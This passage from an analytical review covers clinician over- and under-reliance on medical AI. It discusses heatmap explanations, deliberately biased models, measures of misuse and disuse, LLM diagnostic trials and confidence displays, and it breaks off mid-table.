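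A model trained on adults can make confident errors when it reads a child's chest image. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* warns that such models may mistake normal features of a child's chest for disease, because the lungs, the bones and the thymus (a gland behind the breastbone) change greatly between birth and adolescence. The ordinary confidence score can still be high, since the network has to divide its probability among the categories it knows. Measures of epistemic uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble, are designed to detect unfamiliar cases, but they sometimes miss them. The radiologist has a simpler check, because she can see that the patient is a child and only needs to know that the model was trained on adults.

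Inventing content is a failure particular to LLMs. A summary might mention a drug allergy that isn't in the patient's notes, or a recommendation might cite an article that doesn't exist. Naked Capitalism's *Half of AI Health Answers Are Wrong Even Though They Sound Convincing* (2026) reports a study that asked chatbots for ten scientific references at a time. In 25 attempts, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. LLMs can also pass on other people's mistakes. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes tests of 20 models, which accepted false statements more often from realistic discharge notes than from social media conversations.

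Asking an LLM the same question several times can expose made-up information if the details change between answers, but a mistake the model took from the notes will probably recur each time. A doctor can check many of these errors against a document, which is quicker than rereading a scan. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured wording conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

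### What a heatmap shows

Explanations are supposed to reveal some of the failures that a confidence score doesn't show. A doctor who could see that asthma had lowered a patient's estimated risk would know at once that something was wrong. For images, the explanation is usually a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, found that clinicians have most often evaluated a method called Grad-CAM. It calculates how strongly each area in the network's last image-processing layer raises the score for a category such as "pneumonia", and colours the matching areas of the X-ray.

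The heatmap's colours show which areas influenced the model, but not how the model interpreted them. A heatmap can expose a model that relies on something outside the lungs to diagnose pneumonia. But if the model uses the right shadow and misjudges it, the heatmap will look much as it does when the model is correct. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* notes that, for explanations in general, the features that contribute most to right predictions may also contribute most to wrong ones.

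The checklist also suggests using explanations to add up each feature's influence over many patients. A disproportionate influence of age or race could show that the model is biased. This is work for developers and hospitals, because the pattern appears only across patients.

Explanations can also be less reliable for some groups than for others. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined an AI that rates surgeons' skill from videos. Its explanations were more reliable for one group of surgeons than for another at one hospital, equally reliable for both at a second, and less reliable for the first group at a third.

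### Hospital clinicians and a model with a built-in bias

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment in JAMA that tested whether clinicians use heatmaps to catch a failing model. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat inpatients in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present.

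According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes came without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. In three of the six AI vignettes, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model predicted a high probability of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Another, described in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), diagnosed heart failure in overweight people. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

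Jabbour and her colleagues meant the biased models' heatmaps to be obviously wrong. When a model diagnosed pneumonia from the patient's age, the heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. When a model diagnosed heart failure from the patient's weight, the heatmap highlighted body fat.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The AI changed this as follows:

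| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Each clinician made nine assessments with a biased model, so the fall in accuracy of 11.3 percentage points when no heatmaps were shown amounts to about one extra mistake per clinician. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have.

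With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.2 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was 1.5 points with the accurate model. If clinicians had been using the heatmaps to detect errors, the heatmaps should have helped much more when the model was wrong.

Accuracy alone does not show whether the clinicians overlooked the misplaced colours or saw them and followed the prediction anyway. Jabbour suggests that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates, and many may not have done so. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone who has never heard of such a bias might take coloured bones for a quirk of the display. The experiment did not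 teach anyone about this bias, so it cannot show whether knowing would have helped.

### Breast radiologists and altered recommendations

Pesapane and colleagues obtained a much better result with heatmaps in their 2026 European Radiology study, described earlier, in which they secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. The six breast radiologists read all 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first alone, then with the AI's recommendations, and finally with both the recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps.

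AuntMinnieEurope reports that when the altered recommendation came first, automation bias fell from 36.1% of cases without heatmaps to 17.8% with them. When the recommendation came second, the rate of wrong revisions fell from 33.9% to 17.2%. Automation bias fell most among the two least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

The estimated effect is smaller in the researchers' statistical model, which gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 for automation bias. That ratio would reduce a rate of 36.1% to about 24%.

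On the mammograms with unaltered recommendations, the radiologists were 90.1% accurate with the AI and heatmaps and 86.2% accurate when they read alone, so they don't seem to have achieved the lower rate simply by ignoring the AI more often.

### Why the results differ

The order of the sessions could explain part of the difference. All six radiologists saw the heatmaps last, after reading 200 mammograms with an AI that was often wrong. Some may have grown wary of it by then, and all were looking at the same images for the third time. A month's gap helps people forget individual cases, but not a general impression that the AI makes mistakes. Jabbour's comparison does not have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to see the heatmaps or not. To rule out an order effect in mammography, researchers would have to show half of the radiologists the heatmaps first.

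The two experiments also used different kinds of error. Jabbour's biased models relied on the wrong part of the image, and their heatmaps showed it. Pesapane's team changed the recommendation after the AI had produced it. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered analysis, as seems likely, a radiologist could see a wrong category beside a heatmap that drew her attention to the right tissue, which she could then judge herself. When a model fails on its own, the heatmap and the wrong answer come from the same calculation, so the heatmap may point her to the wrong place. Pesapane's result may therefore show that heatmaps encourage radiologists to look again, but not that they help radiologists recognise a faulty model.

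The participants' skills matter too. A breast radiologist is an expert on the tissue that a heatmap highlights. Jabbour's participants had to weigh an X-ray against the patient's history and laboratory results, and the heatmap covered only the X-ray. The researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. A chest radiologist would probably find it strange to see the collarbones highlighted as evidence of pneumonia, but the experiment did not compare the participants with radiologists.

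Jabbour's experiment is the stronger evidence because it had 457 participants and assigned them at random. It is a good reason not to rely on heatmaps to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model. Pesapane's experiment leaves open the possibility that specialists benefit, but it tested only six radiologists at one centre, with sessions in a fixed order, so it cannot establish whether they do.

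Other research gives little reason to expect a large benefit from explanations. Only 6 of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested whether explanations protect people from the AI's errors. Two found that explanations helped, one had mixed results, one found no effect, and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs that researchers had deliberately made wrong. In the other, more detailed explanations made clinicians less accurate. The two studies that found a benefit did not use standard explanations. One deliberately added friction to the use of the AI, and the other presented contrasting explanations, as in a court case.

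By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it. Greater trust would help patients if clinicians had been ignoring accurate advice, but it is dangerous when the model is wrong. About two thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer.

Some studies of explanations cannot measure error detection. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, participants saw only correct advice. Explanations also don't always overcome under-reliance. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received a highly accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps but did not change their diagnoses. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap did not improve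 radiologists' accuracy unless it came with the model's level of certainty.

An LLM can explain its diagnosis in words, which physicians will find easier to follow than a heatmap, but the explanation can be just as fluent when the diagnosis is wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes a researcher, Xu, who found that physicians deferred to an LLM's explanation especially strongly when they saw it before forming their own view.

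### When outcomes contradict the AI

A doctor who misses the signs of failure in a single case might still learn to doubt the AI if patients repeatedly do not turn out as it predicted. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The experiments were about treatment, but the same question arises when a doctor uses diagnostic software for months and sees her patients' outcomes.

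Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug of unproven effectiveness. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician saw each patient's label before deciding, and learned immediately afterwards whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups responded identically. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

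In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The researchers took the difference, 50, as the correct rating for both groups. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% |
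| First experiment: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment: patients given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Second experiment: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels when choosing whom to treat. After 60 outcomes, they still believed that the drug worked better in the "highly sensitive" group, and they also believed that an ineffective drug worked.

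The physicians' own treatment decisions helped hide the error. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the 30 others. Since the drug worked, about 19 patients recovered in the first group and 14 in the second. The label seemed to predict recovery because the physician had treated more of the patients who had it. To discover the error, she would have had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often whatever their label.

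In the second experiment, about 21 patients recovered in each group. But a physician who mainly remembered patients who took the drug and got better would recall about 16 from the "highly sensitive" group and 8 from the other. Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients also tended to rate it as more effective for that group (correlation 0.57). The design cannot show whether giving the drug more often led to higher ratings or the reverse, but the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that people credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

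The physicians' belief in the labels was more reasonable than it looks. In the first experiment, the groups were so small that even a physician who saw exactly equal recovery rates among her treated patients could not have ruled out a true difference of 25 percentage points. A physician who began by assuming that the AI was competent therefore had some reason to keep believing it. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental.

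The belief that the useless drug worked is harder to defend, because the typical physician left about 26 patients untreated and saw 18 of them recover. Some physicians may have misunderstood the rating scale. Ratings in the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70 in both experiments, which was the recovery rate among treated patients, so many physicians may have reported that rate without subtracting the rate among untreated patients.

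The experiments do not show that the physicians deferred because the labels came from an AI, since no group received the same labels from another source. In 2025, the researchers had obtained similar results with members of the public without presenting the labels as the work of an AI. In the first of the new experiments, the labels' influence on treatment did not depend detectably on how reliable the physicians thought this AI was or on their attitude to AI in general, so asking them how much they trusted the software would not have identified those most at risk.

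Real clinicians have more information about their patients than these physicians had, but they often get worse feedback. A radiologist who passes a mammogram because the software marked nothing may not learn for a year or two that there was a cancer, and she may never learn if another hospital finds it. She is more likely to hear about false alarms, because the women she recalls have further tests. She could therefore come to distrust the software's marks but still trust it when it marks nothing.

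## Over-reliance compared with under-reliance

Experiments that deliberately give clinicians wrong advice are designed to detect over-reliance. To learn whether clinicians miss more correct diagnoses by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice, researchers have to count both errors in the same clinicians on the same cases.

### Eight patterns of reliance

The usual method is to have a clinician record her own diagnosis, show her the AI's advice, and then ask for a final diagnosis. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments from many fields and found this design in 20.

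The first diagnosis, the advice and the final diagnosis can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. The invented figures below describe a clinician who is right in 70 of 100 cases on her own and receives advice from an AI that is right in 80.

| First diagnosis | AI advice | Final diagnosis | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 57 | She kept a right diagnosis that the AI shared |
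| Right | Right | Wrong | 1 | She dropped a right diagnosis that the AI shared |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 | She rejected wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Misuse |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 8 | She accepted right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 14 | Disuse |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | She corrected an error that the AI shared |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | She kept an error that the AI shared |

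She ends up with 76 correct diagnoses, six more than she started with. Here, "misuse" means giving up a correct diagnosis after wrong advice, and "disuse" means keeping a wrong diagnosis after advice that would have corrected it. Both terms have broader meanings in Parasuraman and Riley's paper.

Disuse cost this clinician 14 diagnoses and misuse cost her two, but she also had more opportunities for disuse. She was wrong when the AI was right in 22 cases, and right when the AI was wrong in only 12. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that allow for this, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions:

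relative AI reliance = right advice accepted ÷ cases where only the AI was right = 8 ÷ 22 = 36%

relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected ÷ cases where only the clinician was right = 10 ÷ 12 = 83%

A clinician whose reliance was always appropriate would score 100% on both measures. They leave out the other 66 cases, in which her first diagnosis and the advice were both right or both wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the first diagnosis and the advice already agree. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia and the AI then gives the same diagnosis, her final diagnosis does not show whether the advice influenced her.

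Nearly half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use an older method, based only on the advice and the final diagnosis. A wrong final diagnosis counts as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and as under-reliance if the advice was right. By this method, the clinician in the table over-relied in 9 of the 20 cases with wrong advice (45%) and under-relied in 15 of the 80 with right advice (19%). Schemmer's approach reverses the order, giving 17% for misuse and 64% for disuse. The older method counts seven errors that she had already made alone as over-reliance, and its rate of under-reliance is low because it includes 58 cases that she had already diagnosed correctly alone. Schemmer's approach is closer to Alberdi's definition of automation bias, which also includes unaided performance.

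### More than 300 professionals in six settings

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, counted these patterns in experiments they had run since 2021 with 314 medical professionals. Twelve radiologists classified knee MRI scans, seven orthopaedic specialists looked for fractures on spinal X-rays, and 21 professionals read heart tracings (ECGs). The other 274 took part in three endoscopy studies. Everyone recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated the AI, which was right in 78% to 80% of cases in the five settings where they report its accuracy.

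When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, the professionals switched to its answer 28% of the time and otherwise kept their own. The switching rate, which Cabitza and his co-authors call deference, ranged from 13% for the knee scans to 44% for the spinal X-rays.

They compared misuse and disuse with two scores:

misuse score = log (odds of misuse ÷ odds of rejecting wrong advice)

disuse score = log (odds of disuse ÷ odds of accepting right advice)

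The odds of a pattern are the number of cases that fit it divided by the number that do not. In the table of 100 cases, the odds of misuse are 2 ÷ 98 and the odds of rejecting wrong advice are 10 ÷ 90, so the misuse score is −1.69. The disuse score is 0.63. The pooled scores from the six real settings were similar, at −1.83 for misuse and 0.56 for disuse, which means disuse was more common. These scores imply that professionals who were right at first gave up their diagnosis in roughly one in six of the cases where the AI was wrong, while those who were wrong at first stayed wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI was right.

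The researchers describe automation bias as negligible because the misuse score was below zero in every setting. But a negative score is compatible with a serious problem, since a score of zero means that people give up half of their correct diagnoses when the AI is wrong. In the Barrett's oesophagus experiment, endoscopists gave up 20 of 70 correct diagnoses after wrong advice, which would give a misuse score of about −0.95.

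A general reluctance to change one's mind would also produce both results. Someone who kept 72% of her diagnoses whatever the AI advised would have a negative misuse score and a positive disuse score, even if she had no idea when to trust it. The pooled scores imply that the professionals did better, keeping right diagnoses more often than wrong ones. The design may have added to their reluctance, because people who have just committed to a diagnosis may not want to abandon it.

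Whether 28% is too little deference depends on whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate. The AI in the table is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements, so the clinician would do better by copying it every time (80 correct diagnoses) than by using her own judgement (76). But in two of the six real settings, the AI was less accurate than the average professional, and professionals usually did better to keep their own answer. In one of these, the spinal X-ray study, the specialists deferred the most and also improved the most, by 9.4 percentage points. That result could easily be due to chance, since only seven people took part and each read 12 images.

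The evidence of disuse also varies between settings. The score was clearly above zero for the knee scans and two of the endoscopy studies. It could have been zero for the ECGs and the third endoscopy study, and it was negative for the spinal X-rays.

### A measure that depends on confidence

Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance, the share of all cases in which the clinician accepted right advice, rejected wrong advice or corrected her own error even though the AI was also wrong. If both were initially right and the clinician stayed right, the case counts only if her confidence rose, and if both were wrong and she stayed wrong, it counts only if her confidence fell. The pooled score was 28%, which the researchers classify as "poor".

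The confidence rule has a sensible basis, since agreement from a reasonably accurate adviser usually justifies a little more confidence, but it has a large effect on the score. In the table of 100 cases, 19 count regardless of the clinician's confidence. Her score for the same diagnoses can therefore range from 19% to 83%, which she would reach if her confidence rose in all 57 cases where she and the AI were both right and fell in all 7 where both stayed wrong.

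Suppose instead that she handled all 34 disagreements perfectly but that her confidence never changed when the AI agreed with her. She would get 92 diagnoses right and score 35%, which the researchers call "fair". The rule especially penalizes people who were right and had already chosen 6 on the six-point confidence scale. Their confidence could not rise, so their agreement with the AI could not count.

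The 28% therefore does not mean that the professionals mishandled 72% of the advice. The deference rate and the misuse and disuse scores are more informative because they concern cases where the advice could have made a difference.

Several of the pooled figures also differ between parts of the paper. The average accuracy gain is 2 percentage points in the abstract and 3.5 in the results section. The misuse and disuse scores are −1.83 and 0.56 in the text but −1.50 and 0.70 in the summary table. The same failure was more common whichever figures are used, but the discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the exact sizes.

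### Physicians who left good advice unused

A trial from late 2023 had already suggested that physicians might gain little from a very capable model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual reference sources, while the others had only the usual sources. Graders marked each physician's list of diagnoses, the reasoning for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

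The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The researchers did not record what the physicians thought before they consulted GPT-4, so nobody can count how often the physicians rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. The physicians may also have received worse advice than the 92% suggests. The researchers had refined their prompt for testing GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and only eight of the 50 used such a model every week.

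Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, removed this difficulty by showing everyone in the AI group the same prepared suggestions from GPT-5. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could list three diagnoses for each case. Their answers included the correct diagnosis 57.5% of the time with AI and 37.2% without it, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

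The participants in the AI group first answered on their own. In 178 answers they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, and they corrected 85 of these (48%). The other 93 are cases of disuse. Only one answer changed from right to wrong after wrong advice. Bentegeac and colleagues report this as 1 of 69 (1.5%), but the 69 seem to be all the answers that were right at first, including many where GPT-5 was also right. If so, the rate of misuse among people who received wrong advice must be higher, but one case is too few to estimate it.

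The trial also shows that comparing the same people before and after advice risks overstating the benefit of the advice. The AI group improved by 32 points on its own first answers, but finished only 20 points above the control group, which never saw AI. The two figures differ because only 25.4% of the AI group's first answers were right, compared with 37.2% of the control group's answers. Chance may explain some of this difference, but people who know that help is coming may also try less hard at first.

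Physicians change their minds when the advice is persuasive. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians answered four questions about a patient with chest pain before and after consulting GPT-4, and their scores rose by about 18 points. The study used only one case, and only 12% of the physicians answered its triage question correctly at first, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

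### What the later evidence adds up to

Several randomised trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning now exist, with mixed results, although Sánchez counts the 2023 trial as the only one. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. Bentegeac and colleagues describe a trial in which Everett and colleagues tested two ways of working with an AI. Physicians scored 85% and 82% with the AI and 75% with conventional resources, while the AI alone scored 90%. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an LLM's standard answers raised physicians' accuracy in radiology by 5.0 points, but the confidence interval ran from −1.8 to 11.8. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026)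 reports a trial in which a medical LLM saved physicians time without making them more accurate.

Meta-analyses of such studies suggest a small average benefit. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average physician with an LLM does better than about 58% of physicians without one.

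Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, used stricter inclusion criteria and could pool only two studies for each main outcome. Scores that combined diagnosis and management rose by 4.9 points, but the prediction interval for a new setting runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. For diagnostic accuracy alone, the results of the two studies were too imprecise to show whether LLMs helped.

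For AI in general, *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled five randomised trials and found an improvement of 0.18 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant when one trial was removed. Its breakdown by medical specialty adds up to six trials instead of five, so the analysis deserves little weight.

The gains look larger for fractures. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) pooled 17 studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*. With AI, sensitivity rose from 73% to 87%, while specificity stayed about the same (94% without AI and 95% with it). Junior clinicians' sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points. However, many of the studies used test sets with a much higher proportion of fractures than a clinic would see, sometimes one fracture for every normal image.

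None of these averages shows how much over-reliance or under-reliance there was. A gain of five percentage points could come from five diagnoses in 100 changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, or from 20 changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. The second is more worrying, because 15 patients would have been better off without the AI.

### Children's fractures in Leipzig

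Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, report both numbers for a realistic mix of patients. They had three inexperienced residents (doctors in training) reread 1,672 consecutive X-ray examinations of injured children at a university hospital in Leipzig. The residents saw the medical history and images, recorded a diagnosis, and then saw the output of commercial fracture-detection software.

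The software led the residents to correct a wrong diagnosis for 4.1% of the children and to give up a right one for 1.5%, so their accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.1%.

The residents were initially wrong in 12.5% of cases and corrected about a third of those errors. They changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in only 1.5% of cases, but the software was wrong in only about 13%. If nearly all of these changes followed wrong advice, at least one in nine of the software's errors led a resident to abandon a child's correct diagnosis. The share would be higher if it counted only software errors in cases where the resident was initially right.

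The software alone was 87% accurate, no better than the residents, but residents using it were more accurate than either alone. The kidney specialists had a much stronger tool in GPT-5, yet they were far less accurate with its help than it was alone. The residents could gain because they and the software made different mistakes. A clinician whose tool is much more accurate than she is loses accuracy each time she overrules it without good reason.

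When the software changed a resident's mind, for better or worse, she had usually been unsure of her first diagnosis. Each resident's average initial confidence in these cases was between 1.4 and 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Two of the three residents became even less confident when they switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, unlike the endoscopists in the Barrett's experiment.

The children in this study had already been treated, so it did not test the software in live practice, despite its title. The same hospital later tested a different product in live practice. Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, switched the software on every second day for emergency patients seen outside normal hours, and counted how often senior radiologists revised the diagnosis the next day. The radiologists revised it for 35 of 405 patients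 without AI (8.6%) and 15 of 262 with it (5.7%).

The difference of 2.9 points is close to the residents' gain of 2.6, but it could be due to chance, since the risk ratio of 0.66 had a confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.19. Revisions that led to a relevant change in treatment were rare, with eight without AI and one with it. The researchers doubt that a larger trial at such a hospital would be worth the effort, because specialists there already catch most errors within a day. A small emergency department without a children's radiologist might have more to gain.

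### How realistic the experiments are

In the experiments by Dratsch and Jabbour, between about a quarter and a half of the AI's advice was faulty, far more than is usual for software in use. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but the net effect on accuracy then says little about ordinary practice. Suppose the clinician in the table of 100 cases always responded in the same way, however often the AI was wrong. Per 1,000 cases, the results would be:

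| Cases where the AI is wrong | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 50 | 95 | 5 | 90 |

An experiment with the first AI would find no benefit, although the clinician is no more gullible than she is with the third.

However, her behaviour would probably change. People who see frequent errors may become suspicious, so an experiment with many planted errors could understate how often they would follow a rare one. After months of nearly flawless advice, a clinician might hardly check it. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, all of which are common in hospitals and rare in short experiments. It is an inference that vigilance also declines when AI errors are rare. Dratsch's and Jabbour's experiments could not have tested this, because their participants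 saw wrong advice so often.

The harm from over-reliance is limited, because wrong advice cannot spoil more diagnoses than the AI gets wrong. If the AI makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases, a clinician who always copied it would be right 95% of the time. But overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. In a screening programme with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, software that never marked anything would be right for 995 of them, but a radiologist who relied on it without checking would miss all 5 cancers.

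The results of screening trials in real practice already reflect any loss of vigilance that occurs during the trial. In MASAI, the large Swedish trial, readers using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez also describes a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, in which real-time AI raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. These results are good evidence that the benefits outweighed any omission errors in those settings.

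Short experiments that compare doctors with and without AI would miss any loss of skill that develops with routine use. In one colonoscopy study, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began to use AI routinely. The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so something else may have caused the fall.

It is harder to tell how the lack of real consequences in experiments affects their results. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when a right answer was worth more to them, which suggests that doctors check more carefully when a patient's health is at stake. But 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used members of the public or other novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Doctors with real patients also often have less time to check the advice than people in experiments do.

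Research on LLMs has the same weakness on a larger scale. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 studies of LLMs in clinical medicine, of which 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

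## What happens when clinicians are shown a model's uncertainty

Designers have tried to help clinicians rely on AI appropriately by displaying the model's confidence, attaching warnings to doubtful outputs, or hiding those outputs.

### What existing systems display

A scoping review of articles published up to March 2024 examined 130 decision-support tools that clinicians were using or had tested in practice, or that anyone could access. Its search excluded imaging software, so the results mostly describe tools that calculate a risk or a diagnosis from a patient's records. Ninety of the tools indicated uncertainty, and 68 of these simply gave a probability, such as "risk of X = 70%". A few tools expressed the risk as a number of patients out of 100, drew it as an array of small figures, or put a confidence interval around it. Many used colours, such as red for above-average risk and green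 for low risk.

A probability on its own can be ambiguous. One tool for sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, can display "30.9%" with the label "low risk". The reviewers point out that this could mean 31% of similar patients have the condition, or the patient has it on 31% of nights, or she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep.

The number also does not show how firmly the data support it. An estimate of 31% deserves more weight if the plausible range is 29% to 33% than if it is 5% to 95%, but very few tools gave a range. The trial planned at UCSF will test whether adding a range improves diagnosis.

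Risk labels and colours depend on cut-offs, and only 35 of the articles explained how the developers had set them. In 17 of those, the developers chose the cut-offs arbitrarily. One tool, for example, labels a patient "low risk" below 50% and "medium risk" from 50% to 75%, so patients at 49% and 51% get different labels.

Only one tool's developers had tested how an explicit "unsure" output affected decisions. They checked whether it reduced missed cases. Most evidence about how clinicians respond comes from experiments.

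### A confidence score assigned at random

When clinicians do better on outputs with high confidence scores, it may be because those cases are easier. In an experiment published in 2024, a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University avoided this problem by assigning the scores at random. They recruited 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were residents.

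Each physician looked at eight chest X-rays and then saw findings and a diagnosis from "ChestAId", an AI the researchers had invented. Its advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, and each diagnosis came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%. Some physicians also saw a box around the suspicious area, while the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

The score had no detectable effect on how confident the physicians were in their own diagnoses (p = 0.82) or on how useful they found the advice (p = 0.22). They were more confident when the advice was right than when it was wrong, but they gave the correct diagnosis in only about a quarter of the cases with wrong advice.

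The effect on accuracy depended on whether the physician was a radiologist and what else they saw. When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown typical X-rays. This advantage appeared among non-radiologists only when the score was 80% or higher, and among radiologists only when it was below 80%. The researchers suggest that a box with a high score especially impressed non-radiologists, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of a typical X-ray with a low score.

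This result is hard to interpret because the images varied along with the scores. To imitate a real system, the researchers drew more precise boxes and chose more typical X-rays when the score was high, so the physicians may have been responding to the images instead of the score. The interaction was also only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.04).

Because the scores were random, advice with a score of 90% was no more likely to be right than advice with a score of 65%. Physicians lost nothing by ignoring the scores, although eight cases would hardly have been enough for them to discover that. The experiment therefore can't show whether physicians would benefit from an informative score, one that tends to be higher when the advice is right. It also didn't test how they react to low scores, since none was below 65%.

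### Labels that point the right way or the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, 2026) tested confidence labels that were informative on some questions and misleading on others. The participants were 184 members of the public, not clinicians. Each person answered 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer to each one, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to get 10 of the 20 puzzles right, a better score than that of people in a pilot study, who averaged about 26%.

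The researchers called a label "calibrated" if the AI was right and highly confident, or wrong and only slightly confident. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels. Seven had "miscalibrated" labels, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and the remaining five had the middle label. Seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels.

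The study also reports odds ratios like the ones behind the misuse and disuse scores described earlier. They imply roughly the following behaviour:

| AI's answer | AI's confidence | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Kept a wrong answer in somewhat over a third of cases |
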